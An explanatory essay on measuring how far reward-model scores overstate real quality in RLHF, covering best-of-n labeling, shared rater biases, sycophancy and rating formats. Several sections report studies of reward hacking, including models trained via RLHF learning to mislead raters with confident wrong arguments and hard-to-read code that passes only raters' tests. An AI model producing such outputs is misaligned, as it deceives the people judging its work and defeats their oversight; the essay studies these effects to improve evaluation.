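In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes both to test reward models directly and to evaluate language models trained with them. For the direct test, which required no training, they took 16,038 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and counted how often each reward model agreed with the user. For the second test, they used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, put them on the same website, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

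Accuracy on the human pairs was the best predictor of the trained models' popularity. The main reported correlation was 0.77, which is evidence that labels on ordinary outputs carry some information about optimized ones. Scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of fixed pairs, correlated negatively with popularity. However, the researchers had chosen popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, and a benchmark is less able to separate models that all score highly on it.

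Nine reward models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent interval for a correlation of 0.77 among nine items runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also compared a dozen metrics over a dozen domains, and the highest of many noisy correlations tends to exceed its true value. The outcomes were also close together. The highest-rated trained model led the lowest by 44 points, equivalent to winning 56 percent of their comparisons. Training with four of the nine reward models produced language models rated slightly below the starting model, though the differences were within the margin of error.

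The training method also made over-optimization less likely. For each of 8,000 prompts, the starting model wrote 16 answers. The answer the reward model scored highest became the preferred one, and another picked by random rank became the rejected one. Direct preference optimization then trained the model on these fixed pairs. The model never received scores for new outputs as it changed, so it had less opportunity to learn to produce answers that the reward model overrated. Frick and colleagues point this out and suggest that other measures may be more useful where the risk of over-optimization is higher.

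One of those measures is a best-of-n curve on questions with checkable answers. The researchers sampled 32 answers per question from a single model and calculated how often the reward model's pick was correct as n rose from 1 to 32. On a set of programming problems, many reward models picked correct programs less often once n became large. The gold reward is a program's performance on tests, so the decline could not have come from human or model judges.

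Other studies give mixed results. *RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., 2025) studied both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, and reports that scores on its harder benchmark generally correlate highly with downstream performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The two older benchmarks it compares against reach at most 0.14. All these values are multiples of 1/35, as expected if the researchers ranked only six reward models. With six, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level, so these figures can't establish that any of the benchmarks predicts downstream performance.

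Even a perfect correlation would only help a developer choose among reward models at the level of optimization used in the experiment. It wouldn't measure the proxy-gold gap, so the developer still wouldn't know how much of the proxy's reported gain is real, or whether optimizing twice as hard would make the outputs worse.

### Which test pairs are most informative?

Wen and colleagues varied the test pairs in their experiment with ten reward models, each of which served in turn as the gold model. They first tried ordinary outputs from the language model they would later optimize, but this did not consistently help. Under best-of-n, accuracy on these pairs had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the outcome, compared with 0.75 for the original RewardBench pairs, which came from various models. Under reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.65 for the new pairs and 0.61 for the original ones.

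The quality of the outputs mattered more. Wen and colleagues had the gold model rank several responses to each prompt, then built test sets by drawing the better and worse response in each pair from chosen parts of the ranking. The most predictive pairs matched a response near the top with one from the middle for reinforcement learning, and a middling response with a poor one for best-of-n. The researchers attribute this difference to best-of-n optimizing less strongly, which makes its results depend more on whether the proxy can rank responses of middling quality.

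The prompts must also resemble those on which the system will work. Under best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with the outcome on mathematics at 0.61, but accuracy on programming prompts correlated with it at only 0.24. Under reinforcement learning, even accuracy on mathematics prompts barely predicted the outcome on mathematics, with a correlation of 0.15.

### A labeling plan for best-of-n

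Researchers who want to know how one reward model performs under best-of-n can calculate which outputs it will select, and how often. Take N outputs for a prompt and rank them by proxy score from lowest to highest. Now draw n of the N at random and keep the one with the highest score. The output in position i wins if the draw includes it and takes its other n − 1 members from the i − 1 outputs below it. If no two scores are equal, the probability is

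w(i) = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each output's gold reward by its probability and adding the results gives an estimate of the average gold reward under best-of-n. With 16 outputs per prompt, the weights are:

| n | Top output | Second | Third | Other 13 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
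| 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For n = 8, the top three outputs carry 90 percent of the weight, and the bottom seven can never win. People should therefore spend most of their judgments on the top three. If they judge each of a prompt's 16 outputs once, rater error adds about five times as much variance to the estimate as it would if they divided the 16 judgments roughly in proportion to the weights. Repeated judgments of the same outputs don't reduce the variation between prompts, so a real study must balance them against labeling more prompts.

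The same labels can be used to estimate gold reward at several values of n. Suppose people rate 16 outputs on a scale from 0 to 1, giving the proxy's top output 0.4, the second and third 0.7 each, and the other thirteen 0.5. The estimated gold reward rises from 0.52 for n = 1 to 0.53 for n = 2 and 0.55 for n = 4, then falls to 0.53 for n = 8 and 0.40 for n = 16. The fall comes entirely from the one output in 16 that the proxy overrated, which a random sample of outputs would usually miss.

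Labels on the top three outputs are not enough to measure the gap, because it compares gains from a starting point that is the plain average of all 16 outputs. At n = 1, the other thirteen carry 81 percent of the weight. Researchers can estimate their contribution by having people label one or two of them at random for each prompt. For n = 8, they can choose another of the thirteen with probabilities proportional to the weights, and use its label to estimate the contribution of the remaining 10 percent without bias. Leaving out that 10 percent would shift the estimate by a tenth of the quality difference between the top three and the others that might have won, which could hide a small gap.

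Estimating best-of-n for larger n takes more outputs but hardly any more human labels. Researchers can't estimate best-of-64 from 16 outputs. But if they generate 128 outputs per prompt and score them all with the proxy, the three highest-scoring outputs carry 88 percent of the weight in the best-of-64 estimate, so people still need to label only a handful per prompt.

Wen and colleagues found that middling responses make the best test pairs for best-of-n. This plan is consistent with that finding because they ranked responses by the gold model's score, while the plan ranks them by the proxy's. People may rate an output that the proxy puts first as middling or poor, and those cases produce a gap. Wen and colleagues also wanted pairs that predict which of several reward models will do best, whereas the plan measures what happens with one.

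Reinforcement learning requires a different plan because training changes the model, so rankings of the starting model's outputs cannot replace labels on the trained model's outputs. Researchers have to save versions of the model during training and have people judge outputs from each on the same prompts. In AlpacaFarm, quality peaked within about the first fifth of training, so five evenly spaced versions of that run would have included only one near the peak and four after it. Labeling closely spaced versions early in the run and a few much later would be more likely to locate the peak and still show how far quality fell.

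## What must the human labels be independent of?

Human labels can miss much of the proxy-gold gap even when people label exactly the outputs that optimization selects. Reward models learn from human choices, so they learn raters' mistakes along with their good judgment. If optimization then produces outputs that exploit one of those mistakes, the people who label those outputs may make the same mistake.

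### How a shared error drops out of the gap

Write the proxy's score for an output as

proxy = J + b + u

and the human label as

label = J + cb + e.

J is the quality the study is meant to measure. The term b is a systematic error in the proxy, such as extra credit for length or for agreeing with the user, and c is the share of it that raters hold too. If c is 0 they are free of the error, and if c is 1 they hold it as strongly as the proxy does. The rest of the proxy's error is u, which comes from limited data and imperfect training, and e is the random error in the label. With everything on one scale, subtracting the label from the proxy's score leaves

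(1 − c)b + u − e.

Quality cancels, as it should, but so does the shared error cb. The measured gap is the average of this expression over the selected outputs, minus its average before optimization.

Suppose selection adds 0.5 to J, 0.4 to b and 0.3 to u. The proxy score rises by 1.2, so the true gap is 0.7. Raters with c = 0.75 then label the outputs afresh, so their random errors average out to zero. Their labels rise by 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.8. The measured gap is therefore only 0.4, and the study overstates the gain in quality by 60 percent.

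A shared error can also hide the point where quality starts to fall. Suppose further optimization reduces the gain in J from 0.5 to 0.4 but increases the gain in b from 0.4 to 0.7. The gain measured by the labels rises from 0.8 to 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.7, or about 0.93, even though quality fell. Human labels show a decline only when J falls by more than c times the increase in b.

### Levels of separation

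The labels used to train the proxy are the least independent of it. A reward model learns some of their random errors, so using its score to select among its training outputs favors those whose labels were too high by chance. If this selection adds 0.2 to e, the measured gap in the example shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. New labels remove this error, even if the same people provide them.

New prompts are necessary for a different reason. A reward model is usually more accurate on the prompts it trained on, so u grows less there and the gap really is smaller. A study on those prompts would measure their gap correctly but underestimate the gap on the prompts users will send. The proxy and the raters must also judge replies to the same new prompts. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers compare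 versions of a model saved during training, and found that their reward model had predicted a much larger improvement than the comparisons showed. A significant part of the discrepancy arose because the reward model had scored single replies added to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers had talked with the tested models from the start.

Using new raters removes the influence of particular individuals' tastes. This matters even in large datasets, because a few people often produce most of the data. Bai and colleagues found that about 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80 percent of theirs. If several people have rated each item, researchers can get part of the same independence by holding out one rater's judgments and testing against them.

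Other errors come from the task, so new raters given the same task will repeat them. A vague question or a short time limit encourages any rater to rely on tone and length, so removing these errors requires new instructions or better working conditions.

The remaining level, a different model family, applies when a model does the testing. Two reward models built on the same pretrained language model are likely to share some of u, which human labels don't contain. The second judge in Raychev and colleagues' follow-up, for example, was another Qwen3 model. Using a different family can remove errors from pretraining, but a model from any family will learn b if it trains on the same people's choices.

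Suppose the shared error of 0.3 comes equally from three sources: the original raters' individual tastes, the instructions, and a tendency common to nearly everyone.

| Labels | Measured gain in quality | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| The labels that trained the proxy | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| New labels from the same raters | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| New raters, same instructions | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| New raters, better instructions | 0.6 | 0.6 |
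| True values | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Removing the last 0.1 requires evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's impression, such as a source document or a test that a program must pass.

### Splitting the preference data in half

Bai and colleagues devised a test that needs no new labels. They divided about 140,000 comparisons into two halves and trained separate reward models on each. They then used reinforcement learning to optimize language models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters against one reward model, and scored the results with the other. To give both reward models' scores the same zero point, they subtracted each model's average score on a common set of held-out examples.

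The two scores rose together for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model being optimized gave the higher score. Larger reward models were more robust to optimization than smaller ones.

In the notation above, the two reward models score an output as J + b + u₁ and J + b + u₂, so their difference is u₁ − u₂ and the systematic error b cancels. If u₁ and u₂ are unrelated, optimizing against the first model adds 0.3 to u₁ and nothing to u₂, so the experiment measures a gap of 0.3 when the true gap is 0.7. But u₁ and u₂ are probably related, because both models went through the same kind of pretraining, and in that case the experiment will measure a smaller gap. The researchers call the experiments inconclusive for this reason.

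A separation between the scores is therefore good evidence that the optimized reward model overrates its outputs. The long stretch in which the scores agree is much weaker evidence that quality was improving, because the outputs could have been exploiting an error present in both halves of the data. The design can also exaggerate u, since each reward model learns from only half the comparisons and probably has a larger u than a model trained on all of them. Putting all of each crowdworker's comparisons in the same half would make the test more informative, because the scores could then also separate when the outputs exploit individual crowdworkers' tastes.

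Some errors in this dataset were common enough to appear in both halves. The researchers told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check many facts, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. A separate test, written partly by the researchers, exposed a similar weakness in the reward models. In one example, one reply admits to not knowing how US presidential elections work, while the other claims to have looked it up and gives the total number of electors as 270, when it is actually 538. The reward models strongly preferred the false reply. Unfamiliar text may be part of the reason, since people wrote both replies and the reward models had trained on language-model outputs.

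### When labelers and researchers want different things

The same problem affected an earlier OpenAI project on learning from human preferences (Ziegler et al., 2019). Stiennon and colleagues report that its labelers gave high ratings to summaries the researchers considered fairly poor. The labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the original, and the trained model learned to copy heavily. By the researchers' standard, this preference was an error with c close to 1.

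Stiennon and colleagues responded by managing the labelers much more closely. They gave detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room, sent regular feedback and monitored the labelers' agreement with the researchers throughout. Bai and colleagues, who mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant, found agreement of only about 63 percent on some 320 comparisons, against 77 percent in the summarization study and the 50 percent expected from guessing. The tasks differ, so supervision may not explain the whole difference. Close supervision also makes the labels less independent, because labelers who learn to agree with the researchers will learn the researchers' errors too.

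If researchers can name the feature that raters overvalue, they can adjust for it statistically. A length control estimates how often people would prefer one output to another if both were equally long. In the summarization study, people still preferred the best model's summaries to the references about 65 percent of the time after this adjustment, down 5 points. Length accounted for around a third of that model's advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate human summaries.

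The adjustment removes cb from the labels if length has no value of its own, but a longer summary can cover more of the post. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the right balance between brevity and coverage is a matter of choice. Fully controlling for length may then also remove part of J and make the gain in quality look too small. Together, the adjusted and unadjusted figures show how much of the result depends on that choice, but neither corrects for features that nobody has measured.

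### Confident writing hides errors from raters

Tone is harder to adjust for than length. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested its effect by telling language models to write either cautiously or authoritatively, without showing raters these instructions. Crowdworkers marked whether each response contained various kinds of error. The researchers then carefully checked about 300 responses themselves to estimate the true error rates. These are the shares of responses with factual errors, leaving out refusals to answer:

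| Style | Found by crowdworkers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers labeled more assertive responses as more accurate, while the researchers labeled them as less accurate. If optimization made a model more assertive, crowdworkers could report fewer factual errors while the actual number rose.

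The researchers' percentages seem to rest on only about 60 responses per style, so the difference between 12.5 and 24.6 percent could be due to chance. The crowdworkers' underreporting of errors is more certain. In authoritative responses, they reported one factual error for every eleven the researchers found, compared with more than one for every two in cautious responses. The researchers also knew what they were testing and don't claim their own labels are unbiased.

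Carelessness doesn't explain the result well. In an earlier experiment with a similar setup, crowdworkers passed over 97 percent of the attention checks, and their agreement with each other on factual errors was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. High agreement doesn't rule out a shared error, though, because people who all trust a confident tone will agree. Raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid £0.60 for checking two responses and the median worker earned over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair.

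Hosking and colleagues also asked separate groups to rate overall quality and assertiveness, and the two ratings correlated at 0.68. Raters may reward assertiveness, or good answers may sound assertive, so we can't tell from the correlation how large the bias is.

### Does preference training make people worse judges?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured the effect of optimization directly, using tasks with known correct answers. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem. Thirty-five people with experience in reading and question-answering judged the arguments. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each argument. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had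 ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The raters earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after training.

For the passages, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on the general preferences of Chatbot Arena users. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. This imitated the raters, who usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

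| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, so nearly all of the increase in approval was shared error. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it solved can't explain the rise. Raters spent about as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the earlier ones. With the first reward model, the share of all judgments that were wrong rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than chance.

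One pair of programs shows how this happened. The original model's program passed 58.3 percent of the benchmark's tests but failed the first test the rater wrote. The trained model's program passed only 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the rater wrote. Its code was harder to read, so the rater relied more on running tests.

The correlations from this task show that validating a proxy against human labels, as researchers usually do, can be misleading. The two-test reward correlated at 0.59 with raters' judgments, almost as high as the 0.63 between raters, while actual correctness correlated at only 0.49 with those judgments. A developer who compared the reward with human labels would conclude that it was nearly as good as another rater, but it agreed with the raters partly because it made many of the same mistakes.

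Wen, Zhong and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness and had people judge the outputs on 160 of the problems. Correctness rose, while approval of wrong outputs increased much less than before. The derivation predicts this, because optimization does not specifically push b up when the reward does not include it. The raters' weakness then distorts the measurement only slightly.

The passage results are the stronger evidence that ordinary preference data can produce this effect. In the programming task, the researchers built the raters' habit into the reward, so some exploitation of it was likely. All the models had about 7 billion parameters and dated from 2023, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in current models.

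### How a taste for agreement reaches the reward

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when raters' liking for agreement enters a reward model. The condition applies to a prompt that contains a false belief, and to pairs of replies in which one agrees with the belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, p is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the average of log(p/(1 − p)) over all such pairs is positive, a reward model with unlimited data will on average score agreeing replies higher, assuming that the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices.

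A reward can favor correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1 percent of the time in the tenth. They choose agreement in 54 percent of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of choosing it are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward favors correction. Because one kind of reply that raters firmly reject can outweigh many mild preferences, counting how often raters prefer agreement can give the wrong direction for the bias in the reward.

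Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions to which they had added a user's mistaken belief. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. As n grew, best-of-n made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others. These changes could cancel in an average over all prompts, so a study should report the two groups separately.

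These experiments measured b by comparing reward scores with known answers. They involved no new human raters, so they can't show how large c is. The researchers suggest reducing c by using raters who didn't write the prompts. People who judge replies to their own prompts may share a misconception in the prompt, and they will then tend to prefer replies that confirm it. Chatbot Arena and Bai and colleagues both collected preferences from people who had written the prompts. Using separate raters should weaken the bias, but the researchers who suggested this didn't test it, and some raters may still favor agreement simply because it seems kinder to the user.

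### Do more careful raters measure the same thing?

The obvious remedies are expert raters, more time, access to sources, and questions with checkable answers. The correct answers in the passage task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, which suggests that people can judge such questions well under good conditions. The raters had three minutes, but a passage of about 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read. Time may not explain all of the difference between the two groups' answers, because the untimed readers didn't see a language model's argument for the wrong answer.

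Using experts is a less certain remedy. The comparison by Hosking and colleagues is evidence that careful checkers find errors that crowdworkers miss, but their experts were the researchers themselves, who probably differed from the crowdworkers in motivation and time as much as in knowledge. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback on generated text, adds that different groups of experts may disagree. Checkable facts avoid most of these problems, since a script can test whether a link works and the writing around it doesn't affect the result. But they cover only part of quality. For example, a measure that counted only passed tests would not have penalized the harder-to-read programs.

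One objection to all of these remedies is that changing the rating conditions changes what the labels measure. Hosking and colleagues found that when people checked a response for specific errors before rating it, their overall scores followed those errors more closely than did the scores of people who only rated quality. A developer who wants to know which replies users will like at a glance may reasonably prefer the quick ratings. If careful checkers find a large proxy-gold gap, part of it may reflect a change in the definition of quality.

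The objection is much stronger for matters of taste than for matters of fact. The raters in the passage task were trying to identify the correct answer and earned extra money for doing so, so their three-minute judgments were failed attempts to answer the same question that the untimed readers had answered. But raters may still prefer longer summaries after reading everything carefully. Researchers can tell the cases apart by showing raters what they missed and asking again. A rater who withdraws approval on learning that a link is dead had made an error by their own standard. If a rater still prefers the longer summary, the researchers have to decide whether that view of quality belongs in J.

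Researchers can also measure how much the choice of conditions matters by having people label outputs from before optimization and from its strongest level, under both quick and careful conditions. In the running example, new raters with the original instructions report a gain of 0.7, and new raters with better instructions report 0.6. The difference of 0.1 is the apparent improvement that disappears under more careful judgment. A constant difference in strictness between the conditions doesn't affect this result, because it cancels out when each gain is calculated. If the two gains agree, quick labels are probably adequate for the levels in between, at least for errors that the careful conditions would have exposed. If they differ, the study needs to state which conditions define its gold reward before it reports a gap.

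## What should raters be asked: which is better, or how good?

Raters can choose the better of two outputs or grade a single output on a scale. The format determines what a study can estimate and whether its result can be subtracted from a reward model's score.

### What a choice between two outputs identifies

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only score differences, so adding 5 to every score on one prompt and subtracting 3 from every score on another wouldn't change any predicted choice between replies to the same prompt. Pairwise choices between such replies can therefore show how much better one is than the other, but not whether either is good or whether the replies to one prompt are better than the replies to another.

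That is enough to compare two language models on the same prompts, because each prompt's unknown constant cancels. If each prompt has a fixed reference response, every model's response is compared with that reference, which serves as a common zero for their scores.

The reference has to stay identical throughout the study. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its language models, human raters compared the largest chat model with ChatGPT. Meta's model won 36 percent of the comparisons when ChatGPT received a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message, and 44 percent when it received none. If a study regenerated its references between two rounds, researchers could easily mistake such a change in win rate for a gain in quality.

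### Turning a win rate into a reward difference

If a model wins a share p of its comparisons with the reference, the Bradley-Terry formula gives its lead in reward as

log(p / (1 − p)).

Stiennon and colleagues report that people preferred summaries from their smaller model trained with human feedback to the references 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for a supervised model ten times its size. These win rates convert to rewards of 0.45 and −0.28, a difference of 0.73, so the smaller model should win about 67 percent of direct comparisons with the larger one. This prediction assumes that raters apply the same standard to every pair, but they might judge by coverage when comparing a summary with a short reference and by accuracy when comparing two long summaries.

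The conversion is only approximate when the reward difference varies across prompts. Suppose a model's replies score 3 higher than the reference on half the prompts and 1 lower on the other half. The model wins 95 percent of the first half and 27 percent of the second, or 61 percent overall, which again converts to 0.45, but the average reward difference is 1. The converted difference can even have the wrong sign. A lead of 1 on 70 percent of prompts and a deficit of 4 on the rest gives a win rate of 52 percent, although the average difference is −0.5.

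Converting each prompt's win rate to log-odds separately isn't practical, because with two or three judgments per prompt, many of the rates will be 0 or 100 percent and give infinite values. Researchers can instead convert the proxy's score difference between the output and the reference into a predicted probability of winning for each prompt. They can then average these probabilities across prompts, as they do the human choices, and compare the predicted win rate with the observed one. They should first check that the two rates match for the starting model, since a proxy with badly scaled scores would show a difference before any optimization.

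### Why the reference should be close in quality

With n independent judgments, the standard error of the converted reward is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 400 judgments this gives:

| Win rate | Reward above the reference | Standard error | Win rate after a further gain of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.10 | 62% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.13 | 87% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.23 | 97% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.50 | 99.4% |

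The same improvement in quality moves the win rate by 12 points at the top of the table and by less than half a point at the bottom. Measuring quality as precisely at a 95 percent win rate as at 50 percent takes about five times as many judgments. The reference should therefore be about as good as the outputs that researchers want to measure. Even a human-written reference may not be good enough. For news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' labelers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference summary.

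Raters disagree more when the outputs they compare are close in quality. *Llama 2* reports an agreement coefficient of 0.37 to 0.55, where 1 is perfect, with lower values for models of similar strength. This disagreement is expected when two outputs differ little, and it's no reason to switch to a weaker reference.

If optimization changes quality a lot, no single reference will be close to every quality level. Researchers can use two references and have people compare them with each other, though the error in that comparison adds to the total error. Alternatively, they can use an arena, in which people compare the models directly with one another. LMArena's *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (Frick and colleagues) reports about 190 votes for each pair of models and 2,032 for each model in its experiment. A single Bradley-Terry fit put all the models on a shared scale.

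### Why separate Elo scales cannot be subtracted

Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores on a different scale, where about 174 points equal one unit of reward. Raychev and colleagues fitted a separate set of ratings to the verdicts of each proxy judge and of their gold judge. Between steps 320 and 460 of one training run, the story-writing model's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 under its proxy judge and fell from 803 to 502 under the gold judge.

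The starting gap of 1005 points and the final gap of 1470 both depend on which contestant's rating each fit sets to zero. Subtracting one gain from the other (+164 and −301) removes the arbitrary zeros, but the two scales may still have different units, because an Elo difference also depends on how consistent the judge is. Suppose two judges agree about which of two stories is better, but one picks it 90 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. The first judge's choices put the stories 382 points apart, and the second's put them 147 apart. Subtraction would then give a gap of 235 points between judges with the same taste.

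The directions of change are still informative. The proxy's rating rose while the gold rating fell, so this run went through a turnover by the gold judge's ratings. To measure a shortfall, both judges should compare the same outputs with the same references. Raychev and colleagues did this in a side experiment and reported wins minus losses as a share of all comparisons.

### Ties, strength of preference and best-worst choices

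That net rate treats a tie as half a win for each side. Some studies drop ties instead, which can change the result a lot. If a model wins 30 percent of comparisons, ties 60 percent and loses 10 percent, counting ties as half wins gives a win rate of 60 percent and a reward of 0.41, while dropping them gives 75 percent and 1.10. In *Llama 2*'s comparison with ChatGPT, with 36 percent wins and 31.5 percent ties, the choice hardly matters (51.8 or 52.6 percent) because wins and losses were nearly equal.

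Half credit for ties is usually the better choice for measuring a gap. Most proxies learn from forced choices, and raters who see no difference would presumably split about evenly if forced to choose. The share of ties can also change as models improve. In Meta's training data, the share of pairs that raters marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose greatly over successive batches. If researchers drop ties, this change can alter the measured gain even when the net preference stays the same. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give each side half a vote for a tie but discard pairs whose votes split evenly. That may be reasonable for training a reward model, but in a measurement study those pairs are evidence that quality did not change.

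A win rate also counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. If an optimized model's replies are slightly better in 60 percent of comparisons and much worse in 40 percent, its win rate is 60 percent. On a scale from −3 to 3, where "slightly" counts 1 and "much" counts 3, its average is −0.6. Raters chose among seven such options in *Llama 2* and in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2025), which collected ratings and preferences for the same responses. Researchers assign the numbers to these options and so decide how many slight improvements make up for one serious failure, which makes any conclusion that depends on those numbers weak.

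Training on strength of preference can also change the proxy's units. Meta tested a training loss that pushes the chosen output's score above the rejected one's by a margin, which in one variant was 3 for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". This raised the reward model's accuracy on the clearest pairs from 79.1 to 80.7 percent, but score differences no longer match the log-odds of the raters' choices. If raters pick one reply 90 percent of the time and always call their choice significantly better, ordinary training tends toward a score difference of 2.2, which equals the human log-odds, while training with this margin tends toward about 5.1. Subtracting the human log-odds would then show a gap of 2.9 even if the proxy had learned the raters' preferences perfectly. A study using such a proxy therefore has to convert its scores back to the log-odds scale before measuring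 the gap.

In best-worst choices, raters pick the best and the worst of several outputs. With four outputs, these two picks settle five of the six possible pairings. The answers are still relative, so one of the four should be the reference response. All five results also come from one person's reading of the same texts, and Raychev and colleagues warn that comparisons taken from a single ranking can be dependent. Treating them as five independent judgments would make the standard error too small. The format saves the most effort when the outputs are short enough for raters to remember all four.

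### Ratings on a fixed scale

Ratings give each output its own number, so researchers can average them across prompts and see whether all the outputs are poor, which no number of pairwise choices would reveal. However, one rater's 5 may be another's 6. If stricter raters grade outputs from early in optimization and more lenient raters grade later ones, quality will appear to rise. Each rater should therefore grade outputs from every level of optimization in random order, so that the rater's strictness affects all levels alike.

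Ratings can also saturate, because a summary that already has the top score can't be rated higher if it improves. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers gave the top score of 7 for overall quality to 45 percent of the best model's summaries and 23 percent of the reference summaries.

The same labelers graded coverage of the post, accuracy and coherence separately, and the largest gains were in coverage. Separate questions can reveal a decline in accuracy that better style offsets in the overall score. On factual questions in *Llama 2*, raters sometimes preferred Meta's model for its style when both models had the answer right, so its win rate there doesn't measure factual accuracy. Combining the answers into one score requires weights, and these become part of the definition of the gold reward. Fang and colleagues used model judges that gave factual correctness a weight of 0.25 and clarity 0.10,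 so a gain of 2.5 points in clarity cancels a loss of one point in correctness. *HelpSteer2-Preference* asked raters for five separate ratings and then an overall preference, so researchers could estimate the weights raters apply themselves.

Rating points also have no natural conversion to proxy scores. One solution is to fit a line that predicts human ratings from proxy scores on ordinary outputs, but this line already corrects for the proxy's usual errors, so the measured gap includes only the shortfall beyond those errors. In the earlier example with independent noise, where a third of each reported gain is illusory, the line would have a slope of two thirds and the measured gap would be zero.

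### The rating check in *Llama 2*

Meta trained its reward models on pairwise choices, then used ratings to test whether their scores were meaningful for single responses. Three people rated each response in test sets for helpfulness and safety on a scale from 1 to 7, and the researchers plotted the average reward score at each level of human rating. They concluded that the reward models were "well calibrated" with human preferences overall. The paper doesn't report the number of rated responses or a correlation for this check.

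This kind of plot cannot rule out a large gap. In the example with independent noise, the average proxy score at each level of quality lies on a straight line because the errors cancel among outputs of equal quality. The errors don't cancel among the outputs that optimization selects. The useful plot therefore shows the average human rating at each level of the proxy score and includes plenty of high-scoring responses.

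The researchers recognized that optimization could break the relation, and they also scored their models with a more general reward model and saw no divergence. Yet both their reward model and GPT-4 gave the latest chat model a win rate of more than 60 percent against ChatGPT, while human raters rated the two about equal. This difference is a reason to be cautious about the calibration claim, although it isn't an estimate of the proxy-gold gap because the prompts were different.

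### Setting the scale with two anchors

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) points out that scores learned from comparisons don't provide a reliable threshold for an acceptable response, and adds labels of good, normal or bad to preference data. Fang and colleagues use similar labels to solve a different problem, which arises when raters disagree more about some responses than others.

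Their reward model gives each reply a normal distribution of perceived quality, with mean r and standard deviation s. The probability that raters prefer reply A to reply B is

Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Adding a constant to every r changes nothing, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Doubling every r and every s changes nothing either. Comparisons alone therefore leave both the zero and the unit of this model undetermined, however many there are. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the second ambiguity by assuming the same amount of noise for every reply.

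The anchors are two yes-or-no labels for a single reply, recording whether its quality reaches a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of reaching them, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂. Then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

If the thresholds are at 0 and 1, a reply that reaches them 84 and 50 percent of the time, respectively, has r = 1 and s = 1. A reply that reaches them 98 and 50 percent of the time also has r = 1, but its s is about 0.5, so opinions of it vary about half as much. One threshold would not be enough to determine both r and s, because a reply with r = 2 and s = 2 reaches 0 exactly as often as one with r = 1 and s = 1.

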